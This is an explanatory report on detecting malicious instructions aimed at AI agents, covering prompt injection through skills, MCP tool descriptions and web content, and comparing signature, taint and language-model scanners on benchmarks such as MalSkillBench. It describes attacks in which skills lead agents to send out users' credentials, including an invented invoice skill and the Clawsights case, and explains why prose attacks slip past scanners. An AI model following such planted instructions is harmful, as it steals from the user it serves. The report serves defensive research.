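# Detecting malicious natural-language instructions to AI agents: static analysis and runtime monitoring

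## Malicious instructions to AI agents and the ways of looking for them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. These tools act on real files and accounts, and a person who can influence what the agent reads can sometimes influence what it does. A malicious instruction is text written to make an agent act against the interests of the person it works for. Prompt injection means placing such an instruction in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool description. The instruction may consist entirely of ordinary sentences, which a security product that looks for harmful programs will not detect.

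*Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle that the security company Check Point found in circulation. Haiou rewrites the standing instructions of OpenAI's Codex agent so that the agent advertises a third-party AI service, using prompts and configuration files rather than conventional executable code.

Defenders look for malicious instructions in two main ways. Static analysis examines a file or text without running it or letting an agent act on it. Runtime monitoring observes an agent's actions during real use and sometimes blocks them.

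### How text becomes action

An agent runs in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and the definitions of the available tools. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to act outside the model, such as running a command or sending a message. If it produces a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies to the user.

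A model's context is the text it receives as input at each step. Codex sends the earlier messages and tool outputs with each new query, so a sentence that arrives at the third step is normally still in the context at the fortieth. The model produces only text, and other software acts on that text to access the disk or the network. A check can therefore run after the model proposes an action and before the software executes it.

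Outside text enters the context by several routes. One is the skill, a folder that an agent loads to do a kind of task. It contains written instructions in a file named SKILL.md, often along with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt at startup. The system prompt is the part of the context with the highest formal standing. The agent reads the full SKILL.md only when a task seems to call for it, and opens other files in the folder as needed. Agent Skills, the documentation of the open standard that grew out of Anthropic's format, calls these three stages discovery, activation and execution. The prose in SKILL.md must enter the context to have any effect, but a bundled script can run without its text being loaded there.

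Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through tool descriptions. Many agents get tools from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each server sends a list of its tools with a free-text description of each. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the protocol doesn't limit the length or content of a description, and that agent frameworks copy both descriptions and tool responses word for word into the context. The researchers ran 45 attack scenarios through 12 frameworks and 18 models and found no framework with a deliberate defence. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs, counting any run in which the agent issued the attacker's tool call. In about one in eight of those successful runs, a secret verifiably reached the attacker's server. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7%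 for Amazon's Nova Pro, so resistance to the attacks came almost entirely from the models.

Web pages and emails reach an agent as tool output, after it has opened a browser or a mailbox. Many kinds of people can write this content. For web pages alone, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and outside adversaries.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell reading matter from orders

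Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it cannot interpret any of the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no way to separate instructions from data like this, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens so far, and instructions and data are both just tokens.

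Developers label the parts of a model's context. Bolin lists the roles that OpenAI's interface attaches to each item, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Developers also train models to give the higher roles more weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why. They built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model has assigned to a passage. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the labels. In a short conversation about gardening with the labels in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning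 passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every label removed, the average was still 83%, so the style of the passages alone was enough to produce nearly the same result.

The same measurement predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted text registered least strongly as a user's words to 70% when it registered most strongly.

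*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for any model that maps instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation between them. The theorem does not determine how often attacks succeed, and the 0.4% success rate that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for one model indicates that the rate can be low.

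Even a perfect marker would not protect against malicious skills. An agent should treat a web page only as material to read, but it loads a skill in order to follow its instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, points out that skills and tool descriptions depend on the agent's willingness to follow new instructions mid-task. Because instructions are normal in a skill, a detector has to determine whether they serve the user, not just whether they are present.

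### An example: the invoice-formatting skill

Suppose a developer installs a skill for formatting invoices. Its SKILL.md contains instructions for numbering the invoices, aligning the columns and writing the dates. The instructions also include a step to send each invoice to a web address for a "format check" before delivering it, with the user's cloud credentials attached to the request. The skill's folder contains no scripts and no malicious code. Instead, the agent finds the credentials, composes the request and sends it, using tools that the developer gave it for legitimate work.

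Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, would class this as an instruction-level attack, as opposed to a code-level attack through a bundled script. The attack is hard to spot because each part of it can be legitimate. A skill for deploying software has good reason to use cloud credentials, and many skills send files to a web service. Only the combination, in a skill for formatting invoices, is suspicious. MCP's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three, as the developer's agent has once it loads the skill, is open to data theft even if each of its tools is harmless alone.

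Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes Clawsights, a skill found in public use that is similar to the invented invoice skill but spelled out its commands. It offered users of the coding agent Claude Code a place on a leaderboard. Its instructions had the agent fetch the user's login token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and send it along with a usage "report". When Datadog's researchers ran the skill with the model Claude Opus 4.6, redirecting the upload to their own server, the model recognised the theft and refused. In later tests with Opus 4.7, the agent ran a version of the skill without identifying the theft.

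### The precedent of antivirus software

Antivirus developers went through a comparable change of method. Their early products, in the late 1980s, searched files for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as strings of bytes, found in known malicious material. A signature is quick to check, but someone must first catch and analyse a specimen. From 1990 virus writers produced polymorphic viruses, which changed their own encoding with each copy and so left few constant strings to match. Vendors responded by running suspect programs in an emulator until the hidden part unpacked itself, by scoring suspicious features, and later by watching programs on the user's machine for behaviour such as the rapid encryption of many files. They kept signatures as a fast first filter. Detection of malicious instructions to agents is moving the same way, since prose is even easier to vary than code. One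 large difference is that a sentence in a skill has no behaviour until a particular agent acts on it, whereas a virus carries its behaviour in its own code. The Clawsights tests showed that even two versions of a model may act differently on the same sentence.

### Three questions about a detector

Detectors for malicious instructions differ in what they examine (a stored file, incoming text or an action), when they examine it (before release or during use) and how they classify it (by matching fixed patterns or by using a model). The table compares the main methods on these three points.

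| Method | What it examines | When | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scanner | Stored file | Before release | Fixed pattern |
| Language-model scanner | Stored file | Before release | Model judgement |
| Sandbox test | Actions in an isolated machine | Before release | Fixed pattern, model judgement or both |
| Live text classifier | Incoming text | During use | Usually model judgement |
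| Process and network monitoring | Actions on the user's machine | During use | Mostly fixed pattern |
| Action judge | Proposed tool call | During use | Model judgement |
| Information-flow tracking | Data labels and proposed tool call | During use | Fixed rules |

A language-model scanner is a static scanner that uses a language model to predict what a text would make an agent do. A sandbox test runs a skill with an agent on an isolated machine before release and records what happens. An action judge is a model that decides whether a proposed tool call may go ahead. Information-flow tracking labels data by origin and secrecy, and checks the labels before the agent uses or sends the data. For the invoice skill, a scanner examines the sentence about credentials, while an action judge examines the outgoing request with the credentials attached.

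Vendors sometimes describe a live text classifier as runtime protection. It does run while the agent works, but it is not an action monitor, because it detects that a suspicious instruction has arrived and does not detect whether the agent obeyed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal state, and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On one open model from the Qwen family, a detector trained to recognise the presence of an injection scored 0.898 on attacks that failed but only 0.637 on attacks that succeeded, which matter more. Another detector, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 on the failed attacks and 0.949 on the successful ones.

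A model may recognize an attack and still carry it out. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection and then issued the tool call anyway.

A sandbox test examines an agent's actions, but only under simulated conditions. The tester supplies a made-up invoice and fake credentials and sees what one agent does with them in one run. A developer who installs the skill a month later may use a different model with different tools, and the skill's author may have changed the text by then. Only monitoring real use can record what the agent does under those new conditions.

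### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Recall is the share of malicious cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The counts below are invented results for a scanner run on a registry of 10,020 skills.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
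| Harmless | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Total | 218 | 9,802 | 10,020 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Even with these rates, precision is only 18 out of 218, about 8%, because malicious skills are rare. A reviewer who opens the flagged skills will find about eleven harmless ones for every malicious one. The invented share of one in 500 is not far from that of Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

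On a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless skills, the same scanner would flag 900 of the malicious skills and 20 of the harmless ones. Its precision would then be 98%, although the scanner has not changed. Published tests often have a mix of this kind. For instance, the pattern scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tried flagged 20 of 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless tool descriptions, a recall of 44% and a false-positive rate of 7.2%. Its precision works out to 69%, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice of 45 and 125 and is a poor guide to the scanner's precision on a real registry.

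A file scanner makes one decision per skill, while an action judge may make hundreds in a single task. A 2% false-positive rate per tool call can therefore give the user many more false alarms than a 2% rate per file.

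## Signature and code scanners, and why they miss instructions written in prose

Most scanners for agent skills start from methods first developed for viruses and software packages. These methods apply fixed procedures to a file and do not use a language model to interpret it. They can find a good deal in code, but prose instructions contain little of what they measure.

### How the scanners examine a skill

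The simplest check compares hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and identical files always give the same string. OpenClaw, an agent project with its own skill marketplace, runs this check on every uploaded skill. The marketplace packs the skill's files into an archive with fixed compression settings and timestamps, so that identical files produce identical archives. It then looks up the archive's hash on VirusTotal, a Google service that pools the results of many antivirus engines. A match identifies a known file, but changing a single letter gives a different hash, so the lookup cannot recognise a new skill or an edited copy of an old one.

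Rules written in YARA, a language for describing file patterns, are more flexible. According to VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule*, a rule normally consists of patterns and a condition. The patterns can be plain text, raw bytes or regular expressions, which match families of similar strings. The condition is a true-or-false expression about the patterns. For example, a rule might match any file that contains a certain web address, or both a certain file path and a certain upload command.

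A scanner can also parse a script, breaking it into parts such as assignments and function calls according to the programming language's grammar. This lets it distinguish a call to a function from a mention of the function in a comment, which plain string matching cannot do. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner for skills, has eight checks of this kind, including checks for calls that execute text as code or start another program.

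Taint analysis follows data through a program. The scanner treats some operations as sources, such as reading a password file, and others as sinks, such as sending data over the network. Suppose a script reads a cloud key into a variable called `key`, stores an encoded copy in `packed` and passes `packed` to an upload function. The scanner labels `key` as tainted because its value came from a source. It also labels `packed` as tainted because the script computed it from `key`, and it raises an alert when `packed` reaches the upload function. SkillSpector rates a flow from credentials to the network as critical, its highest level.

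Other checks measure how often each byte value appears, without interpreting the code. In English text and ordinary source code, some characters are much more common than others. Encrypted or compressed data has a nearly even spread of byte values, so a long stretch of such data in a skill suggests a hidden payload.

Finally, a scanner can check the permissions that some skills declare against their code. SkillSpector does this and reports both undeclared capabilities and declared permissions that it finds no use for in the code.

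### SkillsMetric: five checks and one score

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combined five such checks into a risk score from 0 to 100. Each stage produces its own score, and the total is a weighted sum plus a bonus:

S = 0.15 × pattern density + 0.20 × statistical anomaly + 0.30 × dataflow taint + 0.15 × import anomaly + 0.10 × capability mismatch + bonus

| Stage | What it measures | Most points it can add |
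|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and code constructs, relative to the length of the text | 15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Byte statistics that differ from those of harmless skills | 20 |
| Dataflow taint | Chains from a source, through a transformation such as encoding, to a sink | 30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 15 |
| Capability mismatch | Differences between the declared capabilities and the code | 10 |

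Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand. They gave taint analysis the most weight because complete chains are rare in harmless code, and capability mismatch the least because skill authors declare capabilities inconsistently. The bonus is 5 points when two independent stages fire and 10 points when three or more do. Statistical anomaly does not count towards the bonus because material that triggers this stage usually triggers pattern density too.

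A skill with a score of 25 or more counts as detected. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold after scoring 138,133 real skills, 95% of which scored no more than 16.77. With these weights, taint analysis is the only stage that can raise a skill's score to the threshold by itself.

The invoice skill from the previous section shows how the stages treat prose. It contains no scripts, but it has the agent send out the user's cloud credentials.

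- Pattern density may register a mention of credentials or of a web address.
- Statistical anomaly finds the byte statistics of ordinary English.
- Dataflow taint has no code in which to find a source or a sink.
- Import anomaly has no libraries to examine.
- Capability mismatch has no code to compare with the skill's description.

Even if pattern density gave its maximum score, the skill would total 15 points, with no bonus because only one stage fired, and it would pass. If its author had put the same theft into a script that reads, encodes and uploads the credentials, taint analysis alone could add 30 points and the scanner would flag the skill.

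### The test results

Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 harmless skills from public sources and 266 malicious skills that they made themselves. They produced 199 of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real harmless ones and wrote most of the others from scratch. The set covers 16 types of attack, including these:

| Type of attack | Detected |
|---|---|
| Data exfiltration in code | 26 of 28 (93%) |
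| Payload hidden inside other data | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Persistent backdoor | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Encoded payload | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Script fetched from a remote server | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Destructive commands | 0 of 11 (0%) |

The counts for several types are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 72% for 5 out of 12, and 0% to about 28% for 0 out of 11. The difference between data exfiltration and destructive commands is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the 42% figure for prompt injection is only a rough indication.

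That figure also overstates how well the scanner handles prose. The prompt injections it caught contained code blocks, which raised their pattern-density scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that manipulation written purely in natural language carries no code-level signal.

Across all 16 types, recall was 62.4% and precision 63.4%, or about 96 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless skills. Cross-validation, which repeats the test on different splits of the data, gave 89.4% precision with almost the same recall. Both precision figures depend on a test set in which more than one skill in ten is malicious. On the previous section's invented registry, with 20 malicious skills among 10,020, the same error rates would give a precision between 2.5% and 11%.

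### Four reasons why prose defeats these methods

The same instruction can be worded in countless ways. A program must spell a function's name exactly, and a programming language has a limited number of functions for opening a network connection, so a rule writer can list them. But a language model can follow an instruction in any phrasing that conveys its meaning. If an instruction has six parts and each part has five equivalent phrasings, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, versions of it. A single regular expression could match them all, but only if its writer thought of every phrasing and the parts come in the expected order.

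King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured this weakness in Cisco's scanner for MCP servers. They ran its YARA rules alone on the tool descriptions from 1,871 agent sessions. The rules flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the other 1,140, so an alert was almost no help in telling whether an attack had taken effect. Some of the other sessions also involved a tampered server whose attack had no observed effect, so not all the alerts on them were wrong about the text. King and colleagues attribute part of the failure to rules that require particular phrases. The rest arose because 52 of the 82 malicious server modifications in the test left the tool description unchanged, so no rule for descriptions could have caught them.

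Rule writers can broaden their patterns, but this produces more false alarms. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners designed for software packages on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the harmless ones. Datadog's GuardDog flagged only 49 harmless skills but caught only 15.4% of the malicious ones.

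Scanners also cannot determine from grammar whether an agent will act on an English sentence. In a programming language, a parser can distinguish comments, which do nothing, from function calls, which do something. English has an imperative form, but an agent can act on a sentence without it. "The finished invoice goes to the checking service" describes a workflow, but an agent that has loaded a skill containing this sentence may well treat it as a step to carry out. Conversely, "send the file to this address" is an imperative, but it may appear in a security manual as an example of what a thief would write.

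Prose also has no variables or call graph to trace. Taint analysis uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, to follow data through a program. In the invoice skill, the agent puts the credentials into the web request, so this flow of data does not exist until the agent runs. Before then, the only trace of it in the file is the words "credentials" and "send", and a scanner has to understand the sentence to connect them. The relevant sentences may also be in different places. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* that harmful behaviour can depend on SKILL.md, configuration files and the agent's memory together.

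Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Using only its static rules, Cisco's skill scanner caught 46.9% of the attacks that were entirely in code, 72.0% of those that combined instructions with a script, and 18.7% of the prompt injections.

The most basic problem is that malice depends on whether a request fits the advertised task. Guo and colleagues describe it as a relationship between what a skill asks for and what its task justifies, which no rule can match because it is not located at any one point in the file. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, for example, assigns 25 points to a high-severity finding, such as access to credentials, and 10 to a medium-severity one, such as sending data to an outside address. If both patterns matched the text of the invoice skill, it would score 35, in the "caution" band. A legitimate skill that uses cloud credentials to upload software would match the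 same two patterns and get the same score.

This problem affects code as well as prose. SkillsMetric missed all 11 destructive attacks because they used ordinary commands for deleting files or changing permissions, which also appear in legitimate cleanup scripts. To tell them apart, a scanner would need information about which files the user wants to keep. Comparing declared permissions with the code can show that the declaration is accurate, but not that the task requires the access.

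Training a classifier on examples does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three trained prompt-injection detectors scored a planted instruction whose wording was harmless in itself at 0.07 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why warnings set off alarms

A rule that matches an attack phrase will also match it in a text that warns against the attack. A security guide has to quote or describe the attacks it covers, and string matching ignores the surrounding sentence. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless skills raised more YARA alerts on average than malicious ones.

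*PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a very simple prompt-injection detector that learns a weight for each word and adds the weights up. Words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" had high weights. The detector assigned an attack probability of 0.717 to a user's question about why a certain injection phrase was risky, and 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks. Both requests were harmless, but they scored high because people discussing security use many of the same words as attackers.

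The code in security tools causes similar false alarms. When Chen and colleagues inspected the real skills with the highest SkillsMetric scores, they found mostly legitimate tools, such as virus scanners and skills for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). These tools run commands, read credential files and open network connections for good reason. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of 31,132 skills, reports the same limitation in its automated analysis, which flagged such operations regardless of intent.

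Exempting quotations or skills that describe themselves as security tools would also exempt malicious skills with the same features, so a reviewer still has to judge what each passage is for.

### What signatures do well

Despite these weaknesses, signatures are useful because they are fast. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) notes that YARA's scanning time grows only in proportion to the amount of data. SkillsMetric scored 142 skills a second, although it read only the SKILL.md files in that run. At that speed, scanning all 138,133 skills would take about 16 minutes. Chen and colleagues put review by a language model at about one skill a second, which would take more than 38 hours for the same set. A marketplace can therefore repeat a signature scan whenever someone publishes a new rule.

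Scanning the same file with the same rules also gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can see which pattern matched and where. A fixed pattern does not follow instructions, so a skill cannot change the verdict by including text that asks for a different one.

Signatures work best on malware that someone has already analysed. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. Of these, 609 were meant to get a malicious program onto the user's machine, typically by presenting it as software that the skill needed. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of those 609 and raised only 4 false alarms on the 4,000 harmless skills. But its recall on the whole benchmark, which includes many attacks in prose, was 21.6%.

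How much protection signatures offer thus depends on which attacks are used. The collection of published skills suggests that attackers currently rely heavily on conventional malware, which signatures are well suited to detecting. But two accounts were responsible for 81% of that collection, so it represents a few campaigns and is weak evidence about the next one. The strongest outside static scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks in *AgentTrap* (2026).

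Scanners also do relatively well on payloads that an attacker has hidden or encrypted, because the disguise changes the byte statistics or requires unusual code. SkillsMetric caught 26 of 28 payloads hidden inside other data and 25 of 28 encrypted with RSA, but only 13 of 29 that used simpler encodings.

### What a current scanner does not cover

SkillSpector combines nearly all the methods in this section. Its current documentation, NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, lists 68 patterns in 17 categories, including prompt injection, dangerous code, taint tracking, YARA signatures and mismatched permissions. NVIDIA also publishes a list of limitations:

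- The scanner may miss patterns in languages other than English.
- It cannot analyse text in images.
- It cannot analyse compiled or encrypted files.
- It does not run the skill, so it cannot observe what happens during use.

Language and images matter more for agents than they did for antivirus software. Many current models can read dozens of languages and the text in pictures, so an agent may receive instructions that the scanner could not examine. NVIDIA's list does not include reworded English, although King and colleagues found that it caused misses in Cisco's scanner. NVIDIA says SkillSpector's static stage has high recall but gives no supporting test results.

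The documentation also says that static checks can catch suspicious strings, risky dependencies, dangerous functions and permissions that do not match the code. Users have to turn on an optional stage, which sends the skill to a language model, to compare what the skill claims with what its code appears to do and to find what NVIDIA calls "subtle policy issues".

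## Scanners that use a language model to read the text

A language-model scanner can distinguish the invoice skill from a legitimate deployment skill by having a model judge whether each skill's advertised task requires access to credentials and an outside address. A pattern scanner can give the two skills the same score because both mention these things.

### How the scanner reaches a verdict

The scanner builds a prompt from the skill's name and description, the text of SKILL.md, and any scripts and configuration files in the folder. It then asks the model, for example, which files, accounts and outside addresses an agent would use if it followed the skill's instructions, and whether the stated purpose justifies that access. The model returns a verdict, usually with a reason and sometimes with a score. If there is a score, the operator chooses the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold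 catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

In the invoice skill, the model can compare the instruction to attach cloud credentials with the advertised job of numbering, aligning and dating invoices. None of those steps needs a credential, however the author words the request. A deployment skill uses the same credentials for its task, so a good model would not flag them there.

The scanner has to read a skill's files together. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill disguised as a troubleshooting aid. Its SKILL.md contains an instruction to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks ordinary alone, and the theft is visible only from all three.

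Scanning with a language model is far slower than pattern matching, and its results may change when the operator switches to another model. The model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Wang and colleagues warn that such text can mislead it.

### Two variants

One variant saves money by sending only the most suspicious passages to the expensive model. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) splits each skill into units such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small language model then processes the whole skill, and the method measures the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each piece of text while processing the rest. A larger model judges only the five passages that draw the most attention. The method assumes that an agent will follow an injected instruction only if the instruction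 attracts the agent's attention.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the larger model caught 11 with this selection and 10 without it, and raised no false alarms either way. A difference of one skill does not show that selection improves detection. But on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, selection reduced the text sent to the larger model from 1,878 to 660 tokens per skill, and the estimated cost of the scan from $76 to $34.

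Two reviewers with security experience then examined 359 flagged skills. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms, and could not agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% excludes both the security tools and the disputed skills. The reviewers' disagreement over a third of the sample suggests that the text alone often leaves a skill's intent unclear.

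The other variant compares a tool's description with its code. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) have a model summarise what the code does without relying on the description. The model then checks whether the description contains any action or requirement that the summary does not support. For example, if a tool's code only returns the name of the current folder, an instruction in its description to write a file elsewhere is a mismatch.

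Song and colleagues tested this method on 377 tools with malicious instructions in their descriptions and 126 harmless tools. The best of five models was 93.8% accurate. It missed 3.5% of the malicious tools and flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones, mostly because the code in the test set only simulated the described behavior. The weakest model was 23.1% accurate.

The comparison needs source code, which remote MCP servers often do not provide. It also detects inconsistency rather than harm, so a tool that openly describes a harmful function will pass. It could not check the invoice skill, which has no code to compare with its instructions.

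### How MalSkillBench was built

MalSkillBench, which Guo and colleagues released in June 2026, allows a much broader comparison of scanners. Its 3,944 malicious skills come from three sources:

| Source | Skills | Evidence that they are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Skills published by attackers | 703 | Two researchers reviewed each one |
| Skills generated for the benchmark | 3,214 | Each passed a check in a sandbox |
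| Test suites of existing scanners | 27 | The suites label them as malicious |

The researchers collected the published skills by starting from public reports of attacks, searching marketplaces for other skills by the same accounts, and recovering deleted skills from version histories.

These skills covered few kinds of attack, so Guo and colleagues defined 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and position in the skill, and had a language model write examples of each. The model drew on 3,026 known malicious software packages and 20,961 recorded attack prompts, and used real harmless skills as cover. In the resulting set, 1,346 skills carry the attack in code, 1,300 carry it in prose and 568 split it between the two. They call the first type code injection and the second prompt injection.

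An agent ran every generated skill in a sandbox while other software recorded its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A skill passed if the record contained a sign of the attack that the generator had declared in advance, or if a second model judged with at least 70% confidence that the attack had occurred. Skills that failed were rewritten up to three times. In the end, 94.5% of the code attacks and 75.8% of the prose attacks passed.

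The evidence for the labels on the prose attacks is weaker. These attacks leave no system calls to confirm them, so most decisions depended on the second model. Guo and colleagues also accepted a prose attack if the agent recognised and refused it, so the benchmark may include attacks that never worked on the test agent. Two reviewers checked 300 generated skills and agreed with every label.

The 4,000 harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Guo and colleagues treated them as harmless because they had passed the marketplace's own screening, which includes the VirusTotal check described in the previous section. ClawHub may therefore have removed skills that VirusTotal flags before the test, which would make VirusTotal's false-positive rate look lower than it is.

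### How the scanners scored

The table shows the results for VirusTotal, two modes of Cisco's scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and the full mode of a scanner from the software company Sentry. The scans in the last three rows use a language model.

| Scanner | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | Recall on code injection | Recall on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | Not reported | Not reported |
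| Cisco, static | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) | 46.9% | 18.7% |
| Cisco, with model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 96.5% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| Sentry, full | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 99.8% | 97.6% |

Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised its recall on prompt injection from 18.7% to 83.1%, so a model can detect much of what fixed rules miss in prose. In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks and more than 91% of every type of harmful behaviour. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection.

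The other two model-based scanners missed about two thirds of the skills that make an agent insert false or biased content into its answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of them and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%. Honest skills also specify what an answer should contain, so a scanner has to judge whether that content serves the user.

Part of the difference between scanners may come from the models behind them. The researchers ran Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4-mini, and Sentry's scanner with Claude Haiku 4.5. Song and colleagues found a wide range with a single method, which suggests that choosing other models could change the scanners' ranking.

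High recall came with false alarms on harmless skills that install helper programs, run shell commands or request access tokens. On the first section's invented registry, Sentry's scanner would find nearly all 20 malicious skills but also flag about 2,340 harmless ones, a precision below 1%. VirusTotal would find about four malicious skills and flag about ten harmless ones, a precision of roughly 30%. The false-positive rates could be lower on a whole registry, because popular skills may do more than average ones.

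Guo and colleagues did not adapt their generated attacks to any scanner, so recall is likely to be lower against an attacker who does. In June 2026, the security company AIR got a harmless demonstration skill past every scanner it tried, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

### A different ranking on published attacks

On the 703 published skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6% to 74.0%. VirusTotal, an antivirus service, does well here because most of these skills deliver conventional malware, but it caught only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials.

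The two rankings are not completely reversed, though Guo and colleagues describe them as almost opposite. Cisco's model-assisted mode leads on the published skills with 98.2%. Judging by its recall on the four most common behaviours, Sentry's full mode caught at least 648 of the 703 (92%), so it also stays ahead of VirusTotal.

Neither ranking settles which scanner a marketplace should use. The published set reflects a few large campaigns, and the generated set gives similar weight to each of the 108 combinations whether or not attackers use them. A marketplace that expects more attacks written in prose should give more weight to the generated set.

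### Why combining separate tools did not help

A skill contains both code and instructions, so one approach is to pair a code scanner with a detector for malicious instructions. Guo and colleagues tried every pairing of five software-package scanners with six prompt-injection detectors. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, recall could be very high, but so could the false-positive rate. For example, Microsoft's OSSGadget and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails together caught 99.2% of the malicious skills but also flagged 96.4% of the harmless ones. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised almost no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the attacks.

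Adding one tool of each kind to a model-based scanner barely changed its F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Even with the best choice of added tools, Sentry's F1 went from 88.6% to 88.5% and AI-Infra-Guard's from 85.6% to 85.9%.

Requiring all three tools to agree cut the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of the malicious skills would get through. This could still suit a marketplace with few reviewers, because on the hypothetical registry it would raise precision from about 1% to about 5%.

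Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to the evidence each tool uses. A package scanner examines code, and an injection detector looks for text that resembles known attacks. Neither checks whether the code and instructions suit the advertised task, and combining their verdicts cannot add that check. The invoice skill has no code for the package scanner to examine, and the injection detector would find one polite instruction among many.

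MalSkills, a detector built by Wang and colleagues, lists the sensitive operations in each file, using parsing rules for explicit code and a language model for prose and less obvious code. It then links operations that handle the same data and searches the links for harmful chains. MalSkills reached an F1 of 93% on a test set of 200 skills. In a scan of 150,108 skills, it flagged 620, and the researchers found 76 previously unknown malicious skills among the 100 they had reviewed.

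### Classifiers that read tool outputs during use

Live text classifiers are usually small models that screen each tool output, such as an email or a database record, before it enters the agent's context. If a classifier flags an output, the software around the agent drops the output or stops the task. A false alarm can therefore prevent the agent from finishing a legitimate task.

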